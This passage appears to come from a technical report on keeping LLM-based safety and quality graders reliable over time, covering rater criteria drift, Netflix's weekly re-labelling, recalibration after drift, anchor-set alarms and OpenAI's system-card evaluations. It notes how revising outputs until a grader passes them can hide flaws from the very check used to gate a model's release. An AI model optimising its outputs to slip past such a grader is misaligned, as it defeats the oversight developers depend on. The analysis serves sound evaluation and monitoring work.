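Reviewers may also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Shreya Shankar and her co-authors coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine practitioners build graders with a tool called EvalGen. The practitioners started with 100 outputs from a model asked to identify people and other well-known entities in tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the automated checks that best matched their marks. Each practitioner worked for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud.

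Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people initially rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entries were proper nouns. One of the two sometimes marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and her co-authors doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The study was small and short, so it doesn't show how often this happens among trained reviewers with an established policy.

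In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers merged and reinterpreted the criteria they were given, for example by confusing correctness with depth. They became more familiar with the criteria over the first two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. The consistency between the two ratings was only 0.59 on a correlation-like measure where 1 would mean identical ratings. But the average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers gave much the same weight to originality, clarity and the other criteria both times. This looks more like inconsistency than a steady change in standards.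 The researchers' priorities may have been more stable than those of Shankar's participants because the researchers used eight fixed criteria, whereas Shankar's participants could write their own.

Even so, the repeated idea changed a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The gains from this selection disappeared once they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. A developer could check whether clinicians' labelling has changed by hiding a few old responses in each new batch, much as testing organisations re-score old essays.

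## Weekly re-labelling of a deployed grader

A grader in daily use keeps receiving new material, so its developer needs fresh human labels as well as repeats of old ones. Netflix collects fresh labels every week for the graders that check its recommendation explanations, the short texts that tell members why they might enjoy a show. In August 2026 the company described the full cycle, from writing guidelines to replacing a grader that has drifted. Some of Netflix's choices don't carry over to safety graders, because a safety grader's mistake could let a dangerous model through, while a poor explanation might confuse a viewer.

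### From guidelines to a working grader

Netflix's guidelines define a good explanation. Human raters follow them to label a set of explanations and give a reason for each label. The first draft of the grader's rubric, the judging instructions in its prompt, also comes from these guidelines.

Netflix then has the grader judge the labelled explanations and give its reasons. A second language model checks whether those reasons match the raters', and Netflix uses the results to revise the rubric. This should make it harder for a grader to do well with a shortcut, such as treating an apology as a sign of safety. Netflix concluded that a modest set of labels with reasons is more useful than a large set without them. It tested the method against a version that used labels alone, but not against general-purpose prompt optimisers. Both models belong to the same family, so the second may accept a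 bad reason because it would have made the same mistake.

Once deployed, the grader determines which explanations members see. A rejected explanation goes back with criticism to the model that wrote it, for up to three revisions, and Netflix drops it if it still fails. The system handles hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, for a few thousand dollars in computing.

Revising explanations until they pass the grader will remove some flaws and only hide others from it. A safety developer has the same problem if it trains a model with the grader it later uses to decide whether to release that model.

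### The weekly sample and a limit that moves

Each week Netflix draws about 300 explanations from three groups: those it served without revision, those it served after revision, and those it dropped. The sample favours newer titles because Netflix expects drift to appear there first. The design stays the same so that weeks are comparable. At least three raters label each explanation, and their majority label becomes the reference label.

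Sampling the dropped explanations lets Netflix find good ones that the grader rejected. Sampling the responses a grader passes would help a safety developer less in finding missed violations. If 1% of those responses are violations, a sample of 300 will contain about three, too few to measure the grader's sensitivity.

Netflix compares the grader with the raters themselves. It scores the grader and each rater against the majority label and requires

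$$M(J) \ge \text{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(H))$$

Here *M* is a measure of agreement, *M*(*J*) is the grader's score and *M*(*H*) is the set of the raters' scores. The grader's score may be up to two standard deviations below the raters' average. Netflix applies the rule to each of its agreement measures, once for the full sample and once for newly added titles.

The figures below are invented. The standard deviations divide by the number of raters minus one.

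| Agreement with the majority label | Easy week | Hard week, uneven raters | Hard week, even raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| Rater 2 | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 76% | 82% |
| Average | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 6 points | 0 points |
| Minimum for the grader | 88% | 70% | 82% |

A grader that agrees with the majority on 80% of explanations fails in the easy week but passes in the hard week with uneven raters. Netflix wants this because a fixed threshold would penalise the grader for explanations that people also find difficult. But the same grader fails in the last column, where the explanations are just as hard on average. The standard deviation measures how much the raters differ in their agreement with the majority, which is only loosely related to difficulty. With three raters, it is also a very rough estimate, so the limit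 can change a lot by chance.

The raters have another advantage, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. Suppose three raters and a grader are each right 85% of the time, independently. A rater will match the majority label about 87% of the time and the grader only about 81%, although they are equally accurate. Netflix's allowance of two standard deviations may or may not cover that gap. A fairer test would leave out one rater at a time and compare both that rater and the grader with the remaining raters' labels.

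Small samples add further noise. If 60 of the 300 explanations concern new titles and the grader agrees with the majority on 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points.

A limit that falls when raters disagree is risky for a release gate. In the week with uneven raters, a grader could contradict the majority on 30% of the items without triggering an alarm. The limit would also fall if the raters had become careless. A safety developer could combine the moving limit with a fixed minimum, and investigate any sharp fall in human agreement before accepting a lower limit.

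*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system in which staff can investigate both the raters and the grader when agreement falls too far, without assuming in advance which is at fault. One reviewer and the grader label each conversation independently, and a second reviewer decides only when they disagree. If both are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, 300 conversations need about 354 human readings, compared with 900 if three raters read each one. Nobody rechecks the labels on which the reviewer and the grader agree. In this example, about three of those labels would be wrong, and more if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

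### What an alarm sets off

Each week's labels join the pool that Netflix uses to tune and validate its rubrics, whether or not there is an alarm. If the grader falls below the limit on any measure, Netflix does three things:

1. It re-tunes the rubric on the enlarged pool.
2. People review the new rubric before it goes into use.
3. Netflix keeps the old rubric, so that it can switch back.

Each week's labels are used to test the grader before they are used to tune it, so every test uses explanations that the current rubric was not tuned on. A developer could also run both the old and new rubrics on the next sample before choosing between them.

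That comparison needs more than two agreement figures. Suppose the old rubric gives the right verdict on 255 of 300 items and the new one on 270. The new rubric may have corrected 15 errors and introduced none, or corrected 40 and introduced 25. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the new errors negative flips and, as its title indicates, found no signal that reliably predicts them in all cases. Reviewers therefore have to look for them in labelled items. If all 25 new errors concerned one clause of a safety policy, they would be a serious problem.

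Harmless-looking edits can cause many such errors. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small language models. In the worst case, the number of answers that passed a test of proper source citation fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. A person reading the new prompt would probably not have predicted this drop. Its size may not carry over to graders, because the models were answering questions rather than grading and the 30 cases came from a smaller set of handwritten ones.

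A developer can automate part of the review. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tracked grading rubrics through repeated rounds of revision. In one set of tests, performance collapsed when every revision went into use. When revisions first had to pass a gate that combined labelled examples with fixed checks, every measure stayed within six points of its starting value, whichever of three models applied the rubric. On other datasets, the gated rubrics accepted more correct outputs than the ungated ones but caught fewer errors, by up to 4.1 points. Such a gate protects only what its examples and checks cover, so there is good reason to keep a human reviewer as well.

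### Revising the guidelines

The weekly review sometimes reveals problems that agreement scores miss. Netflix's raters found explanations that met every essential criterion but still read oddly, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared superficial tags but came from very different cultural settings. When a pattern like this recurs, Netflix's writing and review experts revise the guidelines and re-tune the affected graders. Raters and graders both work from the revised guidelines, which avoids the mismatch that arises when reviewers use a long policy and the grader uses a condensed one.

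Netflix's account of this step covers re-tuning but does not mention re-labelling explanations already in the pool. If the old labels stay, re-tuning fits the rubric to two standards at once. Suppose the pool holds 2,000 labels and a revision makes 100 of them wrong. If the revision affects new explanations at the same rate, each weekly sample of 300 adds 15 labels that reflect the change. The outdated labels would outnumber these until the seventh week.

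The raters' written reasons could make outdated labels easier to find. If a revision changes the rule on overconfident wording, someone can search the stored reasons for comments on tone and have raters re-label the explanations those comments were about. The search would miss explanations that drew no comment under the old rule, so it works better when a revision loosens a rule than when it tightens one.

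Rollback also becomes less useful after a policy revision. Restoring the old rubric is safe if a re-tuned one performs badly under unchanged guidelines, but if the guidelines have changed, it also brings back the old policy. A safety developer would need to store each rubric with its policy version and supporting labels, and might have to rely on human grading until it has a rubric that works under the new policy.

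### Five weeks without an alarm

Netflix ran the system for five weeks in a controlled experiment on its mobile app, with tens of millions of members. The grader stayed within the limit on every measure in every weekly sample, including for new titles. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and had 0.3% more sessions in which they found something to play. Both differences are relative and statistically significant.

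These gains support showing explanations, but they don't show how much the weekly re-labelling contributed, because Netflix had no comparison group whose grader went unchecked. The lack of alarms could mean that the grader was stable or that the limit was too loose to detect moderate drift. Netflix says its experiments ran for months, so it can't tell how well the cycle would work as conditions change over years. Since no alarm went off, the company has tested its repair process only offline.

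### Recalibrating after a sudden change

Kleinkop and colleagues also tested how well graders recover from the judge drift they induced. Their chatbot conversations came from FairBotBench, a set of 600 in German and English with human scores for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The graders were GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, while the larger GPT-5.4 helped to rewrite their prompts. The study compared five ways of improving a prompt:

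- **GEPA** has a language model reflect on how the grader handled earlier cases and propose new prompts, and it keeps candidates that do well on different subsets of cases.
- **SIMBA** adds rules and worked examples drawn from earlier cases.
- **Rubric synthesis** has GPT-5.4 write twelve new scoring rubrics and keeps the best, or the current one if none is better.
- **Simulated annealing** and a **Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE)** are two search methods for choosing which labelled examples to put in the prompt.

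Kleinkop and colleagues first tried 23 configurations of these methods, alone and in combination, without a sudden change. Using more tokens did not reliably reduce error. With Gemma, a medium-sized SIMBA configuration used about 18.7 million tokens and reached an average error of 0.5 points on the five-point scale, while a larger one used 26.3 million and did no better. Only two configurations, both forms of rubric synthesis that used few tokens, balanced token use and error efficiently for both graders, so a developer that changes its grader model may also need to change its repair method.

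In the drift experiment, the mix of scores changed after item 214 of 500. Recalibration ran on a fixed schedule, at items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The table shows the median improvement over the original prompt for one of the three kinds of conversation stream. A negative figure means the tuned prompt made larger errors than the original.

| | Just before the change | Just after | After the first recalibration | After the second |
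|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, rubric synthesis (medium) | 55.2% | −77.7% | −106.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 56.7% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 53.4% | 28.9% | 47.2% | 52.4% |
| Gemma, TPE (large) | 43.4% | 24.0% | 33.6% | 49.8% |

All four had clearly outperformed the untuned prompt before the change, so performance on past cases did little to predict which would fail. The first recalibration raised the worst one's error to more than twice that of the untuned prompt. In this stream, five of the twelve configurations did worse than the untuned prompt after the first recalibration, but all twelve did better than it again after the second.

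How the study chose its data probably contributed to the poor first repair. Each pass learned from the items that had arrived since the previous pass, but tested candidate prompts on the batch before that. At item 265, the optimiser learned from items 164 to 265, half of which came after the change, but tested prompts on items 96 to 163, which all came before it. It was therefore choosing new prompts by how well they performed on the old mix. Some configurations recovered anyway, so this can't be the whole explanation. A developer recalibrating after a policy revision could make the same mistake by testing new prompts on labels made under the old policy.

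The gains over the untuned prompt may also be larger than they would be in practice. That prompt asked only about bias, but the human annotations also covered toxicity and personalisation, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the reference scores measured.

### When to recalibrate

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried recalibrating in response to errors. The system tracked the average error over the last 20 or 50 labelled items and started recalibrating when that average reached 0.4 or 0.6 points. They tested this with the GPT grader, two optimisers and one kind of stream.

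The quickest setting, with 20 items and a limit of 0.4, did best for both optimisers. Its median error was 0.47 with rubric synthesis, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule, and 0.49 with GEPA, compared with 0.59. Another of the study's tables gives 0.55 for GEPA on the fixed schedule. The slowest setting, with 50 items and a limit of 0.6, had errors of 0.56 and 0.54.

The result may reflect more frequent recalibration rather than better timing. The quickest setting recalibrated most often, and with typical errors near 0.5, a limit of 0.4 would trigger a pass much of the time. That setting could have run as many as 25 passes, compared with six on the schedule. A fair test of timing would give both systems the same number of passes.

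Every conversation in this experiment had a human score immediately. A developer would rarely get labels that quickly. Netflix, for example, labels a few hundred of its explanations each week. Twenty items are also too few when violations are rare. Because a written revision has a known date, a developer can have affected responses labelled under the new policy before it takes effect, instead of waiting for errors to build up.

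Labelled examples in the prompt are the first labels to recheck after a revision, because they influence every later verdict.

### Learning directly from reviewers' decisions

A soft prompt depends even more on past verdicts. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt adds vectors to the input whose values come from training rather than from words, and this training leaves the model unchanged.

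In *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026), Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues trained 32 soft-prompt vectors to reproduce human scores from FairBotBench. They used four small open models (Qwen 3.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B), with 9,615 chatbot turns for training and 1,941 for testing.

Agreement rose for all four models on bias, toxicity and personalisation. The larger Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, overtook two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three. The smallest Qwen model's Krippendorff's alpha on bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75. An alpha that far below zero suggests the model had been misapplying the scale, and Janusko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, on which 5 means harmless. Some of the largest gains may therefore come from correcting simple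 errors in applying the scale. More detailed written guidelines also reduced disagreement, but the soft prompts reduced it more.

The main results are somewhat inflated because they use whichever of two starting points for training did better on the test set. Most gains still held up when Janusko and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. The toxicity vectors also improved agreement on ToxiGen, a separate dataset, but alpha there was only 0.62 for the larger Qwen model and lower for the other models.

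In the experiment most relevant to policy revisions, Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric. The larger Qwen model agreed with human scores at least as well without it, but for Llama 3.1 8B, alpha on toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58. A soft prompt can therefore hold most of what a grader needs to reproduce the scores, in which case editing the written rubric might have little effect. They did not test an edited rubric. They suggest using soft prompts as a basis for periodic recalibration as policies change. This would require new labels each time, as OpenAI's 2022 classifier did.

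Adapting the model requires training only 32 vectors, and a developer can keep the old ones for rollback. But nobody can read a soft prompt, so a reviewer has to judge it by the grader's verdicts alone. That makes it especially important to count negative flips, the items a grader scored correctly before recalibration and wrongly afterwards. Neither this study nor *PromptOps* reports that number.

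### When reviewers depart from the written policy

Janusko and colleagues say their results cannot separate knowledge of the task from the habits of the annotators. The distinction matters when reviewers consistently apply a rule that isn't in the policy. Suppose a policy exempts translations but still forbids summaries of a user's text, and reviewers pass both. A grader that correctly flags eight such summaries among 400 responses loses two percentage points of agreement with the reviewers. Training it on their decisions would restore that agreement but make the grader wrong about all eight.

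Netflix's weekly check could cause the same mistake. It treats the raters' majority label as correct, so if raters share a habit that contradicts the guidelines, a grader that follows the guidelines could set off an alarm. Re-tuning the grader would then train it to copy the raters' habit.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) looked for such cases in more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model at Reddit. A second language model checked whether each decision could follow from the written rules. In a representative sample, it found that 79.8% of the moderation model's approvals of posts that human moderators had removed were defensible. In about 6% of decisions, the moderation model agreed with the human moderators but the rules did not support the decision.

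The 79.8% does not mean that moderators were usually wrong, because a decision counted as defensible if ambiguous rules could reasonably support it, and removing the same post may have been defensible too. O'Herlihy and Català put the most stress on the gap between an F1 score of 45.7% and a defensible share of 92.3%, but this comparison exaggerates the problem because only the defensible share counts posts that both sides approve. A language model judged which decisions were defensible, and in a check on 30 cases its judgments had a correlation of 0.66 with people's.

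Their test on the forum r/AskReddit is more useful for a developer deciding what to do about unwritten rules. The checking model reviewed the same 37,286 decisions with three versions of the forum's rules. It labelled 18.2% of the decisions ambiguous with headings alone, 8.8% with short descriptions and examples added, and 7.4% with the full text, which included exceptions and worked examples. Writing down what experienced moderators know can settle many cases that would otherwise depend on habit.

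Graders may not need to imitate past decisions to match reviewers. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared giving models Bluesky's written policy with giving them examples of earlier decisions. On random posts, the best F1 scores were almost identical, at 0.60 and 0.59, but using examples cost about three times as much with the commercial models. Past decisions can also systematically miss violations. Of 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but had no label from Bluesky, annotators judged 34.6% to be violations. A grader that learned from Bluesky's decisions would pass posts like these. The annotators were researchers without access to Bluesky's internal rules for moderators, so Bluesky might dispute some of their judgments.

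Reviewers sometimes improve on a policy when they depart from it. For example, they may have noticed that a summary of a harmful text is no more dangerous than a translation of it, which the policy's writers overlooked. Before recalibrating a grader, a developer can send each recurring disagreement to the people responsible for the policy and ask which verdict they intended. If they agree with the reviewers, they should change the policy and have the earlier labels rechecked. If they uphold the written rule, the reviewers need retraining, and their labels need correcting before any grader is trained on them.

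## Telling a change in the grader from a change in the system

If a system's scores fall after a developer recalibrates the grader, the system may have got worse or the grader may have become stricter. A developer that mistakes one for the other could withdraw a sound model or dismiss a real decline. *Who Drifted*, published by Yitao Li in June 2026, uses two alarms to tell these explanations apart. The system alarm tracks the scores of new responses, and the anchor alarm tracks how the grader scores an anchor set.

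### How the anchor alarm works

The developer sets the anchors and their human labels aside before monitoring starts. From then on, the current grader re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five new responses. The system can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the grader.

For each re-scored anchor, the developer calculates a gap:

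$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

Here *y* is the grader's score and *h* is the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is 0.5 when they match and lower when the grader is harsher than the human. The baseline, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is the average gap over the whole anchor set on the first day. Because the baseline already includes any harshness the grader started with, only a change in its harshness sets off the alarm.

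The developer then needs a rule for deciding when the gap has really moved. Li uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets on each anchor that the grader has become stricter. Each result multiplies the wealth by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)$$

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier anchors only. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, λ is 1, and scores come in steps of 0.25. If the grader scores an anchor one step below the human label, the gap is 0.375 and the wealth grows by a factor of 1.125. One step above the label shrinks it by a factor of 0.875. If the grader hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, and no betting strategy can be expected to make money. If it has become stricter, the wealth tends to grow. Twenty-six anchors in a row at one step below would take it from 1 to about 21.

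In a fair game, the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20, so with a 5% false-alarm limit, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. The limit covers the whole monitoring period, so the developer can check the wealth after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm.

Watching for several changes at once raises the alarm threshold. Detecting that the grader has become more lenient requires a second betting process, and a grader that scores several criteria needs a pair of processes for each one. Li's main experiments used five criteria and a 10% limit, which meant ten processes and an alarm threshold of 100.

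An ordinary significance test doesn't account for repeated checking. When Li ran one at the 5% level after every new anchor, a practice the paper calls the industry default, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing changed. The e-process raised one in 3% of such runs. A classical change detector, calibrated on 60 streams without a change, kept false alarms to 8% but caught a slightly more lenient grader in only 8% of runs.

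### From two alarms to a verdict

The system alarm also uses e-processes, with a separate one for each combination of criterion and topic. Averaging across topics can hide a decline confined to one of them, and in Li's tests a version that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline of this kind. A cheap grader scores every response and the main grader scores only a sample, which saves money.

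A stricter grader lowers the scores of new responses too, so it can set off both alarms. The decision rule therefore includes a guard window, a number of responses that must pass before the developer blames the system:

| System alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | No change detected |
| Silent | Sounds | The grader changed |
| Sounds | Silent | The system changed |
| Sounds | Sounds earlier, or within the guard window | The grader changed |
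| Sounds | Sounds after the guard window | The system changed |

In the fourth row, the system may also have declined. Once the grader has changed, the developer can't use its scores for new responses to tell whether the system declined, and has to set a new baseline before testing the system again. In the last row, the late anchor alarm is a good reason to reconsider the verdict, although the rule does not require it.

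### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant responses and 1,498 summaries that people had already scored. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main grader. In some runs, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score on a criterion by up to 0.07. In others, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on the assistant responses and 0.23 on the summaries.

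The results below are for 200 anchors, with one re-scored after every five items. The stricter-prompt results use a guard window of 300 items.

| | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient model: change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
| Median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt: grader blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Median delay | 370 items | 205 items |
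| Only the system declined: system blamed | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Only the system declined: grader blamed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Nothing changed: grader blamed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The stricter prompt is the harder test of attribution because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient grader cannot trigger it. But the system had also gotten worse in half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt. The paper counts "the grader changed" as the correct verdict for those runs, so its success rate doesn't measure whether the system's decline was detected.

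The method missed 17 of the 60 system declines in the assistant responses, and for some combinations of topic and criterion the system alarm detected no declines. The absence of both alarms is therefore weak evidence that a system is still performing well.

Accurate attribution depends on a fast enough anchor alarm. With only 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 items, the system alarm usually went off well before the anchor alarm. In a test with a large artificial shift in the grader, the rule then wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant responses and 58 of 60 on the summaries. A longer guard window helps, and its only drawback is a slower verdict. With the stricter prompt and the full anchor set, lengthening the window from 50 to 300 items cut wrong verdicts on the assistant responses from 29 to 10 out of 120.

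The recommended setup cost about 64% as much as having the main grader score everything. A version costing 21% missed most system declines.

A delay of 498 items corresponds to about 100 anchor gradings. A developer that plans to replace its grader does not need to wait for these to accumulate, because it can have both versions grade every anchor before the switch. The e-process is more useful for changes that a provider does not announce.

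*MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems, addresses the same risk by logging the grader's identity at each run and comparing scores with past baselines. The log makes known changes easy to trace. But if a provider swaps the model behind an unchanged name, the recorded identity stays the same, and a shift in the scores of new material could come from either the grader or the system.

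### Changes that an average gap can hide

Suppose a new grader flags five more compliant anchors than the old one did and misses five more violations. These errors cancel in the average gap, so the anchor alarm would probably not go off even though the grader makes ten more mistakes.

Zhang and Yang (2026) found changes of this sort in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which compared old and new versions of three open models as graders of machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. Across all proposals outside the anchor set, the average difference was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote specific reasons for each. Only Qwen's change was mainly a shift in the average, with version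 3.6 about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than version 3.5.

Each kind of change needs a different response. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 anchor gradings before a new version of the grader goes into use. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the developer should not use the new grader. If the ranking of the items has changed more than it does between two runs of the same grader, the developer should re-score everything or keep the old version. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, adjusting the scale may be enough.

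They formalised the audit's thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two pairs of commercial models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended adjusting the scale. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the larger pool. The adjustment reduced the 33% to 19%, still a lot of changed verdicts for a release gate. The anchors were a poor guide to the size of the change because there were only 48 of them, deliberately chosen to include sound and flawed proposals.

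The audit treats a grader as collapsed if more than half of its scores are identical. A pass-or-fail safety grader would nearly always meet that condition, because most responses are compliant. Its sensitivity and specificity on the anchors are better checks, along with a count of the verdicts that have become wrong under each clause.

### Grading the same outputs with different prompts

A developer that stores a system's outputs can test a change to the grading prompt directly. Yuchen Zhu did this in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a study for the *Catch, Adapt, and Operate* workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. Zhu kept every output unaltered and recorded which model and version of the grading prompt produced each score, so anyone can trace a figure in the final tables back to the original text.

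Zhu first changed the prompts given to the systems. The outputs were supposed to have three sections, and some prompts stated this explicitly while others only implied it. Three models acted as graders, each scoring outputs from the other two providers. With explicit prompts, 8 of 48 outputs failed the structure check. With implicit prompts, 34 of 48 failed, and the average total score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. All of these scores came from a baseline version of the grader.

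Then Zhu changed only the grading prompt. ChatGPT graded the same eight Gemini outputs, written in response to implicit prompts, under three versions:

| Grading prompt | Outputs failing the structure check | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Version 1 | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| Version 2 | 0 of 8 | 10 |

The outputs were identical, so the system did not cause the difference. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a change from eight failures to none, but eight outputs graded by one model are weak evidence of how often prompt edits have such large effects.

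The second experiment also makes the first harder to interpret. If version 0 was the baseline grader, as the overlap between the experiments suggests, eight of the 34 failures were outputs that both later versions accepted. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect how the original prompt defined the required structure. Human labels for the eight outputs could show which version applied the definition correctly.

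Zhu recommends fixing the version of the grader during a comparison and never pooling scores from different versions.

### Anchors that a policy revision makes wrong

Frozen labels are useful only while they remain correct. *Who Drifted* acknowledges that if the meaning of a criterion changes, the anchor alarm still detects disagreement with the old labels, but that disagreement no longer shows that something is wrong with the grader. The paper suggests re-labelling the anchors periodically and leaves the details to future work.

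In the translation example, suppose the developer uses its 400 labelled responses as an anchor set and updates the grader to pass all 12 translations, as policy 2 requires. The labels still follow policy 1, so this correct update looks like drift, and the developer might undo it.

Whether the alarm sounds depends on the mix of anchors. Translations make up only 3% of this set, so even with the best fixed bet, a two-sided 5% alarm would take roughly 400 anchor gradings to sound. If the set contained only translations, it could sound after seven. A grader unaffected by the revision would not trigger the alarm with either set.

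*Who Drifted* does not test a remedy, but one follows from its method. The developer re-labels the anchors under the new policy and keeps the old labels. It then has both the old and the updated grader grade the same stored responses, and compares each set of verdicts with each set of labels:

| Grader | Labels | Agreement | On the 12 translations | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
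| Old | Policy 1 | 98.5% | 11 of 12 | How well the grader worked before anything changed |
| Old | Policy 2 | 96.0% | 1 of 12 | The effect of the policy change alone, if the grader stays as it is |
| Updated | Policy 1 | 95.8% | 0 of 12 | The effect of the grader change alone, judged by the old rules |
| Updated | Policy 2 | 98.8% | 12 of 12 | Whether the updated grader applies the new policy |

Only the last comparison can justify using the updated grader under policy 2. The third shows the same low agreement that would worry a developer who had kept the labels frozen, but the breakdown shows that all the lost agreement is on translations. The second shows how much agreement the developer would lose by keeping the old grader. If the old grader's agreement with the policy 1 labels had also fallen since the original test, its provider might have changed the model before the developer updated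 the grader.

The other 388 responses are a further check because the revision did not change their labels. In this example, both graders agree with the labels on 383 of them. Suppose the new prompt had also made the grader miss six violations about weapons that the old one caught. Agreement on these responses would fall to 377 of 388 under either the old or the new labels, so the policy change could not explain the fall. The developer can also keep the alarm running on these anchors while reviewers re-label the rest, provided someone has checked that the revision does not change the anchors' labels. The developer has to recalculate the baseline for this smaller set using the old grader's verdicts.

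The comparison can still confuse a change in policy with a change in reviewers. If the policy 1 labels are a year old and today's reviewers supply the policy 2 labels, some labels may differ because the reviewers' standards have shifted. Having today's reviewers label a sample under both policies would reveal this, much as re-scoring old essays reveals a change in essay raters. If the updated grader has both a new model and a new policy prompt, the developer also needs to test the old model with the new prompt to tell whether the model or the wording caused a new error.

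Once the updated grader passes, its average gap from the policy 2 labels becomes the new baseline, and the e-process starts again from 1. The developer can then compare the old and new systems by using the updated grader to score stored responses from both under policy 2, so that the grader and the rules are the same for both. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it ran its August 2025 model on the mental-health tests it introduced that October. Reviewers still need to label some responses from each system, in case the grader's sensitivity differs between them.

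## OpenAI's release evaluations from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI compares its old and new models at each major release and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. The 2026 cards include a score that fell because a grader misjudged translations. They also show that OpenAI released a model even though two of its scores had fallen significantly.

### How the cards use graders

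OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes the basic method, in which a grader checks each response against OpenAI's policy. The resulting compliance score is called not_unsafe, and OpenAI also used it for the mental-health tests it added to GPT-5's card in 2025. A second score, not_overrefuse, is the share of harmless requests that the model complied with. Both scores are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect not_unsafe score.

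OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because models' scores on its standard tests eventually had little room to rise. The new benchmarks use conversations resembling difficult examples from real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that staff built the benchmarks around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

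OpenAI does not report the number of conversations alongside the scores, but readers can infer it for two categories. Every extremism score in the April, May and July cards is a multiple of 1/53 to three decimal places, and every gore score for a reasoning model is a multiple of 1/65, so these sets probably contain 53 and 65 conversations. At those sizes, one response can move an extremism score by almost two percentage points, and a gore score of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ten points.

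OpenAI estimates violation rates in ordinary use from representative traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took de-identified conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labelled the new responses automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would be marked as potential harassment if no other safeguards were in place. Only the last response is new, so this method can't test whether GPT-5.5 would have made the earlier conversation worse.

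### The translation error in GPT-5.5's hate score

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 in the hate category, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The share of responses graded as violations more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. OpenAI left 0.868 in the table and explained the problem in a footnote.

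The case resembles the invented translation example, except that OpenAI does not say whether its policy had changed. The grader may have applied an outdated rule or misapplied one that had not changed. A developer needs to know which, because an outdated rule could have affected other clauses too.

The footnote also does not give enough information to correct the score. GPT-5.5's true score would be 1.000 if translations account for all the flagged responses, or 0.943, the same as GPT-5.4's, if they account only for the extra 7.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4's score could contain the same error, since OpenAI does not say how many of that model's flagged responses were translations.

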